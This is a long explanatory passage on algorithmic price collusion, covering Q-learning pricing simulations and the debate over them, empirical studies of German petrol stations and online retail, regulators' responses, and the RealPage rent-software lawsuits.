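The index is 0 if the programs earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across all the settings and averaged 0.85 in the main experiment, which corresponds to a profit of about 0.32 per seller per period.

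The two programs charged the same constant price in only 28% of the sessions of the main experiment. In another 37% they settled on two different prices, and in the rest they cycled through prices, usually repeating every two periods. These results bear on Kühn and Tadelis's objection that sellers need to talk to settle on a price. The programs had no way to choose a price in advance, and chance events in each session seem to have determined which prices they reached.

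### The forced price cut

High profits do not prove collusion, because programs would also earn them if they had not learned that a price cut would be profitable. Economists generally use "collusion" only for high prices sustained by a threat of retaliation. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs' prices had stabilized, then forced one program to charge the price that would maximize its immediate profit for a single period. They then let it set its own prices again and observed how both programs behaved.

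When one program was forced to cut its price, the other typically cut its own in the next period. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced program lost more from the response than it had gained from the cut. For example, when both programs had been charging 1.78, the other program responded with a price of about 1.54, and the forced program lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit.

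After a small forced cut, both programs priced even lower in the next period before their prices recovered. The program that had been forced to cut kept its price down as soon as it regained control, before its rival had reacted, apparently because it had learned what usually followed a cut. These details are hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to their earlier level, though that is possible.

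The mechanism is easier to follow in Den Boer and colleagues' version of the market, which allows only two prices, the competitive price (low) and the monopoly price (high).

Suppose each program charges the high price if both charged the same price in the last period, and the low price if they charged different prices. A program that cuts its price earns 0.3679 that period instead of 0.3375, a gain of 0.0304. Because the two programs' prices then differ, both charge the low price in the next period and earn 0.2229. The program that cut its price therefore earns 0.1146 less in that period, or 0.1089 less after discounting, which is more than three times its gain. Both then return to the high price because their last prices were the same.

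A program can learn this by trial and error, without any concept of punishment, because its estimate for each price includes the value of the situation that follows. When undercutting repeatedly leads to a period of low prices, the estimate for undercutting falls. When a rival is likely to charge a low price, the estimate for also charging a low price rises above the others.

### Harder markets and faster learning

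Calvano and colleagues also tested markets where this kind of deterrence should fail. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that the programs gave little weight to future profits, the index fell to 0.16. Programs without memory produced a similarly low index. Part of the remaining index came from the price grid, which does not contain the exact competitive price and can by itself produce an index of about 0.12. So these programs priced more or less competitively when collusion could not last, unlike those of Waltman and Kaymak.

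Other changes to the market reduced the index by less.

| Change to the main experiment | Average index |
| --- | --- |
| None (two identical sellers) | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost is half the other's | 0.76 |
| Demand varies at random, moderately or strongly | 0.80 or 0.70 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |

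The result for four sellers is striking compared with the laboratory experiments of Huck, Normann and Oechssler, in which groups of four people essentially never colluded. Random entry weakened the punishments most, leaving them so mild that a price cut was profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

The programs learned slowly, as Ashwin Ittoo and Nicolas Petit had predicted. At a middling setting they needed 850,000 periods on average, or about 24 years if they changed prices every 15 minutes, as Trod's software did. Training in a simulation takes only a few seconds, but a program trained against one rival may not be able to coordinate with another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

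### Other simulated routes to high prices

Timo Klein had been studying a similar question with sellers that take turns changing their prices. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), Klein found that Q-learning programs could reach collusive equilibria when there were few possible prices. With more prices, they increasingly settled into cycles in which the sellers undercut each other step by step until one jumped back to a high price. In an early version with six prices, the profit-gain index was about 0.5. Taking turns may make coordination easier, because each seller must keep its price fixed while the other responds.

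Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai described in 2021 how pricing programs can arrive at high prices without retaliation. Their programs experiment with prices and estimate demand as if they had no competitors. When sales contain little random noise, two such programs form similar estimates from similar data, and their price experiments begin to move together. A seller that raises its price then loses few customers, because its rival has raised its price too. Its program estimates that customers are not very sensitive to price and keeps the price high. When sales are noisier, the experiments do not move together, and prices end up close to the competitive level.

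### Collusion or a failure to learn

The cause of the high prices affects what a regulator should expect. Better programs should solve the problem if the existing programs have failed to notice a profitable price cut, but may make it worse if the existing programs have learned to deter each other from cutting prices. Calvano and colleagues later called the first case spurious collusion and the second genuine collusion.

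John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes produced clear examples of spurious collusion in work circulated from 2021. Their simulated sellers offered identical products, so the cheaper one took the whole market and competition should have pushed the price almost down to cost. Prices stayed far above cost, even though some of the programs had no memory and others gave no weight to future profit.

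These programs updated only the estimate for the price they had just charged, so their other estimates could become outdated. For example, a program might try a price of 1.2 several times while its rival charges 1.1, sell nothing, and lower its estimate for 1.2. If the rival later settles at 1.7, a price of 1.2 would win every customer, but the program may never try it again. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes also tested programs that calculated in each period what every other price would have earned. With this change, prices became competitive.

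In their first reply, *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues blamed the way these programs explored. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had given every price an unrealistically high starting estimate. A program that starts this way tries a price, earns less than estimated, moves to another, and stops exploring once its estimates match what it earns. The programs used by Calvano and colleagues start from neutral estimates and experiment at random for a long time.

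Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, compared the two methods in the same market, where each unit costs 1 and customers pay up to 2. Under random exploration, programs without memory almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Programs that started from inflated estimates settled much higher. When the programs had a memory and gave enough weight to future profit, they earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit under random exploration, and they again responded to the forced price cut. Calvano and colleagues also pointed out that a program needs information about demand to calculate what other prices would have earned, so the remedy that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found does not work for a program that starts without this information.

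Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin reached a similar diagnosis for programs that ran batteries, buying and selling electricity. The programs quickly learned to trade in a way that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin attributed this to too little exploration, whereas others had suspected that the programs were too sophisticated. They found that a regulator might improve the outcome by intervening while the programs were still learning.

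Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza showed mathematically how programs without memory can keep alternating between high and low prices. Each program chooses between cooperating (a high price) and defecting (a low one). When both defect, each earns little and quickly lowers its estimate of the profit from defecting, until cooperating looks better and both switch. While they cooperate, an occasional defection is profitable and raises that estimate again. The estimates for the two choices can therefore stay almost equal, so the programs keep switching between them. This requires limited exploration, and it stops if the programs update both estimates at once.

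The reply from Calvano and colleagues is convincing on its main point, since their programs priced competitively when deterrence was impossible. It is less reassuring about real markets, because spurious collusion tends to appear when programs run few random experiments. These experiments cost a company money, so a company that trained its program on real customers would want to limit them.

### The objections of den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel

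Den Boer and colleagues disputed that the programs were genuinely colluding. They began with the two-price market, where they could identify every possible strategy. In 1,000 simulations, 41% of the pairs learned the strategy described above, which punishes a cut for one period. Another 2.4% learned to punish a cut forever, and 3.6% always charged the low price. The remaining 53% learned strategies that were not in equilibrium, meaning that at least one program could have done better with a different strategy. Yet both programs charged the high price about 75% of the time. Many of the high prices therefore had a cause other than a stable system of punishment.

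They also argued that the forced price cut could not establish genuine collusion. In their counterexample, only the second program punishes undercutting, so it could undercut the first forever without any response. Yet if a researcher forces the first program to cut its price, both prices fall for one period and then recover, just as they would under genuine collusion.

This shows that the price pattern does not prove an equilibrium, but lopsided pairs of this kind probably do not explain most of Calvano's results. If a researcher forced the second program in such a pair to cut its price, the cut would be profitable. The two programs are interchangeable before training, so a researcher who always forces the same one should pick the unpunished program about half the time. Fewer than 5% of the forced cuts were profitable, so lopsided pairs could make up only about a tenth of the sessions.

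Another objection was that the programs learn to collude too late for the resulting profits to matter much. They need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, but with a discount factor of 0.95, everything a seller earns after period 165 contributes less than 0.1% of the total that the program is supposed to maximise. During the first 165 periods, the programs choose prices almost entirely at random, which is profitable in this market because most of the 15 available prices are above the competitive one. Two sellers that always chose at random would each earn 0.2799, an index of about 0.5. If the available prices were centred on the competitive price, the same sellers would earn less than under competition.

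A discount factor closer to 1 gives later profits more weight and is more realistic for a company that changes prices every hour. But in the two-price market, the share of pairs that learned to collude fell towards zero as the discount factor approached 1. Training in a simulation avoids the wait for a program to learn in a real market, but den Boer and colleagues doubted that a company could build a good enough simulation without already knowing how its customers respond to prices.

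Finally, they asked why a company would choose Q-learning. They let it compete against Exp3, a standard method that picks prices at random but is more likely to pick those that have earned more. They scored each program on the same scale from competition to monopoly, but counted all discounted profits from the first period onward. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learning programs scored 0.49 each. If one company switched to Exp3, it scored 0.62 and its rival scored 0.26. If both switched, they scored 0.37 each. As with the choice of price in a single month of the two-shop example, each company does better by switching whatever its rival does, but both do worse if both switch.

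This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because it covers only about the first 84,500 periods. At that point, a Q-learning program with these settings still picks its price at random 71% of the time, so Exp3 beat a program that had barely begun to use what it had learned. According to Calvano and colleagues, a fully trained program would be harder to exploit. They found that their programs typically fell short of the best possible response by well under 1%.

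### The theory in 2025 and 2026

Later work has confirmed the pattern that Calvano and colleagues found but has not settled what it means. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, a study mainly about language models, Tran and Yu (2026) copied a running market, forced a price cut in the copy, and compared it with the original. Q-learning programs responded with a cut 1.3 times as large as the forced one. A seller maximising its current profit would have followed only 29% to 44% of the cut, so the response was larger than ordinary competition would produce. In a simulated trading market, however, Q-learning traders came most of the way to the cartel outcome even though none responded when another deviated.

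*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reproduced the high prices and the response to a forced price cut in 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs. But in 1,023 of the pairs, at least one program could have gained by changing its strategy. Calvano and colleagues had found that both programs played a best response in about half of the sessions in their main experiment. Even when the response makes one particular price cut unprofitable, a program may still gain from another strategy. The count of pairs does not show how large the gains were.

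*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) suggests that the gain from a one-period price cut can be very small. It replaced Q-learning with a newer method that uses neural networks. After each experience, this method also adjusts its estimates for similar prices, and it experiments more where it is uncertain. The programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six years if a period lasts an hour. In 36% of simulations, the punishments they had learned made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the others, a cut typically gained only hundredths of a percent.

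Theorists have worked out more exactly when spurious collusion occurs. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can sustain high prices without punishing rivals for undercutting them. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists the conditions that earlier studies identified: programs explore little, update their estimates only for prices they have charged, and often make the same choice at the same time.

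The division into genuine and spurious collusion may also be incomplete. Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that prices can approach the monopoly level even when neither seller threatens to punish the other or makes an obvious mistake in pursuing its own profit. One seller installs a standard learning program that guarantees it about as much profit as the best fixed price would have earned, and the other then optimises against that program.

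Den Boer and colleagues have maintained their position. The final version of *Artificial Collusion*, published online in June 2026, adds that the simulated sellers use the same program with the same settings and start it at the same moment. It argues that this much coordination suggests an explicit cartel agreement, which the law already forbids. Competitors might also have the same program because they bought it from the same vendor, but then they would no longer be the wholly independent sellers that the original concern was about.

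### What a regulator could conclude

Before 2018, a competition authority could treat autonomous collusion as speculation. The simulations then showed that separate programs, with no shared vendor and no instruction to collude, could reach high prices and respond to price cuts in ways that usually made the cuts unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues published their code, so an authority could run the simulation itself. They thought the result should "probably ring an alarm bell", because competition law is lenient towards tacit collusion partly on the assumption that it is difficult.

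Researchers also thought an authority could demand a company's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of the market, forcing price cuts if necessary to see how the program responds. An authority cannot rerun a manager's decisions in this way. It would first need a reason to suspect the company, and the dispute over the punishment test shows that the results would need careful interpretation.

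Competition authorities could not tell from the simulations whether any company was using such a program, and companies rarely disclose how their pricing software works. The simulations also did not establish that the programs would behave the same way in a market where costs, products and competitors all kept changing. Calvano and colleagues had varied most of these conditions one at a time, and had not tested lasting shocks to a single seller's costs. In a July 2020 article for competition authorities, Calvano and colleagues called algorithmic collusion a real risk but said its seriousness was still difficult to assess. To assess it, economists needed prices from before and after real sellers installed the software, and some had begun to collect them from German petrol stations.

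## Measurements in petrol and online retail, and why regulators waited

German petrol stations are unusually easy to study because, since August 2013, the law has required them to report each new price in real time to a unit of the Bundeskartellamt, which passes it on to websites, phone apps and satnavs. The rule came from official concern about tacit collusion and was meant to help drivers find the cheapest station, but it also let every station see its rivals' prices in real time. Pricing software became widely available to German stations in about 2017, so economists had detailed prices from before and after.

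Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu analysed these prices in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition: Empirical Evidence from the German Retail Gasoline Market* (2024). It was the first study of how competition changed when many real sellers installed pricing software.

### Finding the stations that used software

Nobody had published a list of the stations that bought the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for signs of it in each station's prices. Clark and Ershov describe tracking how many times a day a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to a rival's change, and how strongly its prices responded to the cost of crude oil and to local weather.

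For each behaviour, they tested every week in a long window as a possible turning point and picked the week with the sharpest change. A new manager might cause one sharp change, so they counted a station as an adopter only if its sharpest changes in at least two of the four behaviours came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified. Most of the changes fell in the summer of 2017, which is when vendors' advertising suggests the software arrived. The method has probably missed some adopters and included some stations that changed their habits for other reasons.

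Comparing adopters with other stations would still be misleading, because stations chose whether to buy the software. A station might buy it because a new rival is taking its customers. Its margin, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price, could then shrink even if the software helped. Or an ambitious manager might buy the software and also raise margins in other ways.

Assad and colleagues dealt with this by using the adoption rate of each station's brand. Suppose 70% of one brand's stations adopt the software and only 5% of another's do, probably because the first brand's headquarters helped to pay for it. A station of the first brand is then much more likely to have the software, for reasons that have little to do with its own street or manager. Economists call the brand's adoption rate an instrument. Assad and colleagues estimated the effect on margins using only the part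 of stations' adoption that this rate explains.

This works only if nothing else the brand did at the same time raised margins. For example, a brand whose headquarters took over pricing from local managers in 2017 could show the same pattern. As a check, the January 2021 draft replaced the brand's adoption rate with the quality of local broadband, which cloud-based software needs and petrol brands do not control. The estimates were similar but somewhat larger.

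### What happened to margins

Adopting pricing software raised margins by roughly 15% on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Software could also raise margins harmlessly, for instance by predicting demand better. But better predictions would also benefit stations with no local competitor, and those stations showed no significant increase.

In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted algorithmic pricing. The size of the rise is less certain than its direction, because the estimates changed as Assad and colleagues revised their method.

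| Version | Average rise in margins | Rise where every station adopted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2020 draft | 12% | Nearly 30% |
| September 2020 working paper | 9% | 28% |
| January 2021 draft | 9% | 38% |
| Final version, according to later summaries | About 15% | 30% to almost 40% |

Summaries of the final version differ on the last figure. Clark and Ershov gave almost 40% in 2023, the announcement of a 2024 talk by Ershov gave 30%, and Frick gives almost a third. The drafts also used three behaviours instead of four, and the January 2021 draft classified about 30% of stations as adopters. But in the working paper, the January 2021 draft and the published article, adoption by only one of two stations made no difference. In the January 2021 draft, prices rose by 4 cents a litre where both adopted, or €2 for filling a 50-litre tank.

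In that draft, margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the software. If the software had only improved the stations' forecasts, or if a vendor had programmed it from the start to keep prices high, margins should have changed within weeks. The long delay is easier to explain if the programs had to learn how their rivals react. It also means that an authority checking a market six months after installation would have found no increase in margins.

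A year is far less than the two decades or more that the simulated Q-learning programs would have needed with real customers, but commercial programs start with a station's past prices and sales rather than from nothing. The small amount of data is a bigger weakness. The prices in the January 2021 draft end in December 2018, so a station that adopted in mid-2017 had only about six months of prices left after the year's delay.

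Where both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing, each also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. These changes resemble what the simulated programs learned to do, and they appeared at about the same time as the higher margins.

### What the petrol study leaves open

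The study supports the claim that pricing software weakened competition between German petrol stations. It is weaker evidence that separate programs learned to collude, because Assad and colleagues could not see which program each station used. Harrington (2024) reports that stations in Germany widely adopted software from one vendor, a2i Systems. If two neighbouring stations used it, the vendor might have designed a pricing rule that suited both. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that learned collusion and a vendor's design have different implications for regulators. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the vendors or petrol brands.

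*Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (2021) rated the study's support for algorithmic collusion as "weak positive". That seems about right for the early draft it assessed, and perhaps slightly harsh for the final version. The contrast between markets with one adopter and markets with two is hard to explain by anything except competition. The inferred adoption dates and the missing information about vendors were still problems in the final version.

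### Sellers on Amazon

Earlier research on online retail addressed a narrower question. For *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (2016), Le Chen, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson collected four months of data on all sellers of 1,641 best-selling products. They found more than 500 sellers whose prices closely followed a visible target, such as the lowest competing offer or Amazon's own price. These sellers won Amazon's "Buy Box", the default offer on a product page, more often than others, even when they were not the cheapest.

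Chen, Mislove and Wilson showed that automated repricing was common, at least for popular products, and that it went well beyond a few sellers of posters. But they could not see the sellers' costs or compare the prices with those people would have set. Their method also detected only programs that followed an obvious target, so it would have missed any that had learned a subtler strategy.

Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion* (2022) studied how pricing programs affect each other's prices. Many of them undercut the cheapest rival, which drives prices down, but some sellers had their programs periodically "reset" to a much higher price.

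Suppose two sellers undercut each other by a few cents at a time until a $20 product costs $15. At night, when few people are shopping, one seller's program raises its price back to $20. The other program is set only to stay just below its rival, so it raises its price to $19.99. The first seller loses few sales, and both start the next day close to $20. The undercutting rule has helped raise the price, as profnath's rule did with the book about flies.

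*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes Musolff's patterns as consistent with tacit collusion. The patterns do not require a program that learns, since a person can choose to reset the price every night. This is close to Ezrachi and Stucke's "predictable agent" scenario. The price cycles also do not establish whether buyers pay more overall than they would without automation, because the programs undercut each other aggressively between resets.

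### Higher prices from unequal speed

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) showed that software can raise prices even when sellers do not collude in any sense. It tracked the prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two could change their prices once a week, one once a day, and two within the hour. The faster retailers charged less for identical products, and the weekly ones charged over a quarter more than the fastest.

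An example shows why this difference in speed can raise everyone's prices. Suppose two shops sell competing products that cost them nothing to supply. Each sells 42 − 2p + r units a day, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If both set their prices at the same time, each charges 14 and earns 392 a day.

Suppose one shop changes its price weekly, while the other uses a program that reacts within the hour. The program always picks the price that earns the most that day, which is (42 + r)/4, where r is the slow shop's price. If the slow shop raises its price to 15, the program raises the fast shop's price to 14.25. The slow shop then sells 26.25 units and earns 393.75, slightly more than before. If the fast shop had stayed at 14, the slow shop would have sold 26 units and earned only 390. The slow shop raises its price because it can rely on the program to follow part of the way. The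 fast shop gains more, earning about 406, and customers of both shops pay more.

Neither firm gives up any profit to keep the price high, and neither threatens the other. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, point out that the slow firm competes less hard simply because it knows the fast one can undercut it. Antitrust law can do little here because the firms have made no agreement.

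Brown and MacKay estimated that the retailers' pricing technology raised average prices by about 5%, but this figure depends on the accuracy of their demand model. The direct comparison between retailers does not isolate the effect of slow repricing, because a pharmacy chain may charge more than a large online shop for many other reasons.

Unequal speed does not easily explain the German results, because margins did not rise when only one of two stations installed faster software. Two fast programs that match every price cut could keep prices up without learning anything, but then the increase should have taken less than a year. Lee fairly calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice "now substantial", but the evidence that programs in real markets learn to collude by themselves comes mostly from one study.

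### Why the agencies kept studying

Competition authorities wrote most of their main papers on algorithmic pricing before this evidence was complete. At the OECD's 2017 roundtable, every participating authority stressed the need for further study, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog. The two US agencies told the roundtable that companies were unlikely to be breaking the law if they independently adopted similar pricing software, even if the software made it easier to follow each other's prices. The Federal Trade Commission returned to the subject at a public hearing in November 2018.

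The CMA's economists published *Pricing algorithms* in October 2018, two months before the working paper by Calvano and colleagues. They expected software to increase the risk of collusion mainly in markets where sellers could already coordinate, and thought the most immediate risk came from competitors using the same vendor. The French and German authorities could draw on the new simulations in their joint 2019 study, but they left open whether the results would apply to real markets. By the time the CMA published *Algorithms: How they can reduce competition and harm consumers* in 2021, it also had the 2020 draft of the petrol study. It accepted that autonomous collusion was a clear concern in theory but was less sure that it was happening in practice. It started a programme to analyse algorithms and asked the public for evidence.

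Regulators waited partly because existing law had been enough for the cases they had seen. Spain, for example, acted against estate agents who coordinated through shared brokerage software. The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) describes this case and a French complaint that failed. The complaint alleged that a vendor's software let carmakers coordinate the prices of spare parts, and the accused were cleared in November 2022. Most respondents to the CMA's request for evidence also thought that the law covered most harms from algorithms, though some of them made an exception for autonomous collusion.

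The authorities also doubted that many companies used software capable of learning to collude. Surveys, mostly in Europe, found that a substantial minority of firms used programs to monitor rivals' prices. Most of these firms adjusted their prices by hand or treated the software's output as a recommendation, and few let it change prices automatically. The OECD warned that the surveys were too few and too small to support general conclusions.

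Some official bodies said the law might need to change if better evidence appeared. According to Clark and Ershov, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, said in 2018 that more monitoring was needed. It suggested that if the evidence appeared, the government could make companies prove that their algorithms had not contributed to a violation, and could extend liability to the outside experts who supply the software. A British government panel wrote in 2019 that with further evidence of tacit coordination by algorithms, "a change in the legal approach may become necessary".

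The petrol study was evidence of roughly this kind, and it had little visible effect on the legal position. The OECD devoted a full text box to it in 2023, using the 28% figure from the working paper, but still found no conclusive evidence that autonomous collusion was a significant problem, and its staff knew of no cases of it. In its note for the same OECD meeting, Germany relied on the 2019 joint study and concluded that it was too early to say whether the law would have to change. It mentioned the petrol price register as a service that helps drivers, but not the study that used the register's data to find higher margins.

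Authorities could have obtained some of the missing evidence themselves. Assad and colleagues had to guess which stations used software, but an authority can require companies to answer questions. The Bundeskartellamt had done something similar in 2018, when Lufthansa's fares rose by 25% to 30% on average on some routes after its main domestic rival became insolvent. In its preliminary investigation, it found that airlines set the pricing algorithm's parameters separately for each flight and changed them by hand, which undercut any idea that the software had set fares without human involvement. Clark and Ershov recommended a census of petrol-pricing software, a much smaller step than changing the law, which would show whether neighbouring stations used the same program.

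Regulators had stronger grounds for caution about remedies. The OECD listed several ideas from Michal Gal, including one that would make the cheapest seller hold its price for a time so that others could profit from undercutting it. But rules about the timing of price changes can have unintended effects. After the Iran war pushed up fuel prices, a German ministry proposed in March 2026 that petrol stations raise their prices at most once a day (Siemroth 2026, *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*). The proposal was not aimed at pricing software. DICE, a competition research institute in Düsseldorf, later found that margins rose after Germany restricted price increases to noon, most of all at small chains and independent stations.

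The OECD was less hesitant about the risk from shared vendors. It thought the biggest threat was probably several firms using the same vendor's software, and suggested that authorities identify the markets where this happened. It cited the petrol study in support, although Assad and colleagues had not been able to tell whether the stations shared a vendor. Its other examples were two sets of lawsuits brought by private plaintiffs in the United States, one over software that recommended hotel rates and the other over software that recommended rents.

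## Rent-setting software and the renters' lawsuits, 2022 to 2026

The rent lawsuits began with a news investigation. On 15 October 2022, ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported on RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommended rents to many of the largest landlords in the United States. Three days later, renters filed the first suit, *Bason v. RealPage*. By April 2023, more than 20 similar suits were before one federal court in Nashville.

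The British and Lithuanian authorities had relied on insiders who came forward, but the renters could start with RealPage's marketing, in which the company and its customers explained how the software worked and boasted about the results.

### How the software recommended a rent

RealPage sold three main pricing products. It bought YieldStar from a large landlord, Camden Property Trust, in 2002. In 2017 it bought a competing program, Lease Rent Options (LRO), and in 2020 it launched AI Revenue Management, which combined the two.

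YieldStar and LRO originally used different data. Jeffrey Roper, whom RealPage hired in 2004 to improve YieldStar, built a data warehouse that collected clients' records from RealPage's other products, such as its software for leasing managers. It held the rents that tenants actually paid, while advertisements show only asking rents. Donald Davidoff, LRO's main developer, told ProPublica that he had used public market data and asked lawyers about the legal limits to avoid any suspicion of collusion. Roper also knew about that danger. He had run revenue management at Alaska Airlines, one of the airlines in the fare-signalling case of the 1990s, and federal agents had once taken a computer from his office.

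Suppose a landlord has a two-bedroom apartment that will be empty next month. The program uses past leases to estimate how demand changes with the rent. It also counts how many other apartments in the building will soon be vacant and checks what similar buildings charge, for example within half a mile or a mile. The landlord can adjust settings such as how full the building should be. The program then recommends a rent for that apartment on that day, and the property's staff accept it or ask for a different one. Ryan Kimura, a former RealPage executive, told ProPublica that staff typically objected to 10% to 20% of the recommendations.

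RealPage has acknowledged that it feeds its clients' internal rent data into the pricing software, but maintains that each client sees only aggregated, anonymous figures for nearby competitors. Former employees agreed that a client could not look up an individual rival's unpublished data.

The renters allege that RealPage kept a "peer list" for each property, naming the competitors whose data would influence its rents. They also allege that clients could review the list and ask RealPage to add particular competitors. A judge of the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee summarised these claims in *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (2023), at a stage when he had to assume that they were true.

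The renters also allege that RealPage pressed its clients to follow the recommendations. Each client worked with a RealPage pricing adviser or a manager RealPage had trained. The advisers checked the recommendations daily, tried to keep acceptance at 80% to 85%, and expected a business reason for any override. One adviser might look after several competing landlords. From late 2019 RealPage recorded which employee asked for each override, and at quarterly meetings it told some clients how much revenue it thought their overrides had cost them.

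If these allegations are true, the advisers did some of the checking that Trod and GB eye had to do by email. A landlord who knows that the same company is also checking on competing landlords has more reason to expect them to keep their rents up.

### Why empty apartments matter

Most landlords used to prioritize keeping their buildings full, a policy the industry called "heads in beds". In 2017 RealPage's chief executive, Steve Winn, told investors about a client that had aimed for 97% or 98% occupancy. After adopting YieldStar, it ran at 95% while its revenue rose by 3% to 4%. If revenue rose by 3.5% and occupancy fell from 97.5% to 95%, the average rent must have risen by about 6% (1.035 × 97.5/95 = 1.062).

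An innocent explanation for this is that the client may have been charging too little and the program may have found the mistake. But a rent increase can also be profitable because competitors raise their rents at the same time. Suppose a landlord rents out 98 of its 100 apartments at $1,500 a month, collecting $147,000, and then raises the rent to $1,590. If nearby landlords make similar increases, perhaps 95 apartments stay rented and the landlord collects $151,050. If the others don't raise their rents, perhaps only 88 stay rented and the landlord collects $139,920, less than before the increase.

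The renters argue that the landlords raised rents because they expected their competitors to do the same. A single landlord's vacancy figures cannot prove this, because they would look the same if the landlord had raised rents for another reason.

### What ProPublica found

ProPublica drew on public statements, interviews with people who had built or used the software, and local property data. Its evidence included a promotional video from a 2021 RealPage conference, in which a RealPage vice president asked a colleague, Andrew Bowen, what part the software had played in recent apartment rent increases of as much as 14.5%. "I think it's driving it, quite honestly," Bowen replied. RealPage told potential clients on its website that YieldStar could help them beat the market by 3% to 7%. Roper told ProPublica that leasing agents had too much empathy with tenants, and complained that landlords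 who set their rents too low cost "the whole system".

RealPage had more than 31,700 clients across all its products, not just its pricing software. The pricing software handled about 1.5 million apartments in 2017, and the purchase of LRO doubled that, to roughly 16% of the 19 million apartments in American buildings with five or more units. The Justice Department looked closely at the purchase and let it go ahead. Winn had told investors that the combined company would not have enough pricing power to justify concern.

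However, local markets can be more concentrated than national shares suggest. In a Seattle postal district that includes the Belltown neighbourhood, ten companies managed 70% of the 9,066 market-rate apartments in larger buildings. All ten used RealPage's pricing software in at least some of their buildings, though it may not have priced all the apartments in that 70%. The owner of one building there had told investors in 2008 that it was introducing YieldStar. Rents at that building had risen by 42% since 2012, compared with 33% at similar buildings downtown. A few streets away, a manager who refused to use such software had raised one tenant's rent by only $50 a month.

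Two buildings provide very little evidence of how the software affects rents. ProPublica acknowledged that the software's effect was hard to separate from that of the housing shortage, and that RealPage's clients might simply prefer cities where rents were already rising. The investigation had much stronger evidence about the mechanism. It established that competitors' private data went into the recommendations and that some of the people selling the software believed it pushed rents up.

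ProPublica also connected the software to the warnings of the previous decade. It interviewed Maurice Stucke, co-author of *Virtual Competition*, who thought RealPage's user group, where competing landlords met privately, could be a sign of collusion. It also repeated Maureen Ohlhausen's "guy named Bob" test. Within days, lawyers made much the same argument in court.

### The Tennessee ruling

The combined suit in Nashville named RealPage and about 50 large landlords. On 28 December 2023, Chief Judge Waverly Crenshaw refused to dismiss the claims of ordinary renters, who alleged that the landlords had been fixing rents since about January 2016. He dismissed a parallel suit by renters of student housing.

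The landlords argued that the renters had to allege facts tending to rule out independent decisions. Crenshaw answered that this standard applies later, once the renters have had access to internal documents. At this stage, they only had to plausibly allege an agreement.

The renters' best quotation came from a case study on RealPage's website, in which an executive at the landlord ECI Group said of LRO in 2019 that "we are all technically competitors" but that it "helps us to work together". The renters called this direct evidence of a conspiracy. Crenshaw considered it significant but not direct, because a reader would still have to infer that the landlords were working together to fix prices. Davidoff also said he had built LRO on public data, although the renters allege that RealPage had begun merging it with YieldStar by 2019.

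Because the renters had no direct evidence, they needed parallel conduct and plus factors. They cited the move away from "heads in beds" as parallel conduct and supported this with executives' statements and a statistical analysis of four cities. In Atlanta, changes in the vacancy rate explained 83% of the variation in rents from 2011 to 2016 but only 19.3% from 2016 to 2022. Rents in Orlando, Dallas and Phoenix also became less closely tied to vacancies. The landlords did not dispute this analysis at the hearing stage, but it compares each city with its own past, so it cannot separate the effect of the software from that of anything else that changed after 2016, including the pandemic.

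The landlords pointed out that several of the executives' statements dated from well before 2016. Crenshaw agreed, but found that landlords could have joined the same scheme at different times. He was less persuaded by graphs of individual landlords' rents in nine cities. The graphs showed that rents rose between 2013 and 2023, which would be unsurprising in a competitive market, and he saw no difference in the trend before and after the alleged start of the conspiracy.

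The landlords' sharing of their data persuaded Crenshaw most, and he considered it a plus factor. Each landlord had given RealPage confidential information about its rents and apartments, knowing that RealPage would require the same from its competitors and use all of it to recommend rents. Crenshaw reasoned that this would make no sense for a landlord acting alone, because its data would help its competitors set their rents. It was worth doing "if and only if" the landlord knew that it would benefit from their data in return.

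The argument is good evidence that landlords agreed to pool data, but weaker evidence that they agreed to raise rents, because a landlord might want its competitors' figures just to forecast demand more accurately. To show an agreement to raise rents, the renters relied on RealPage's promise to beat the market, mainly by raising rents, and on the advisers who monitored compliance.

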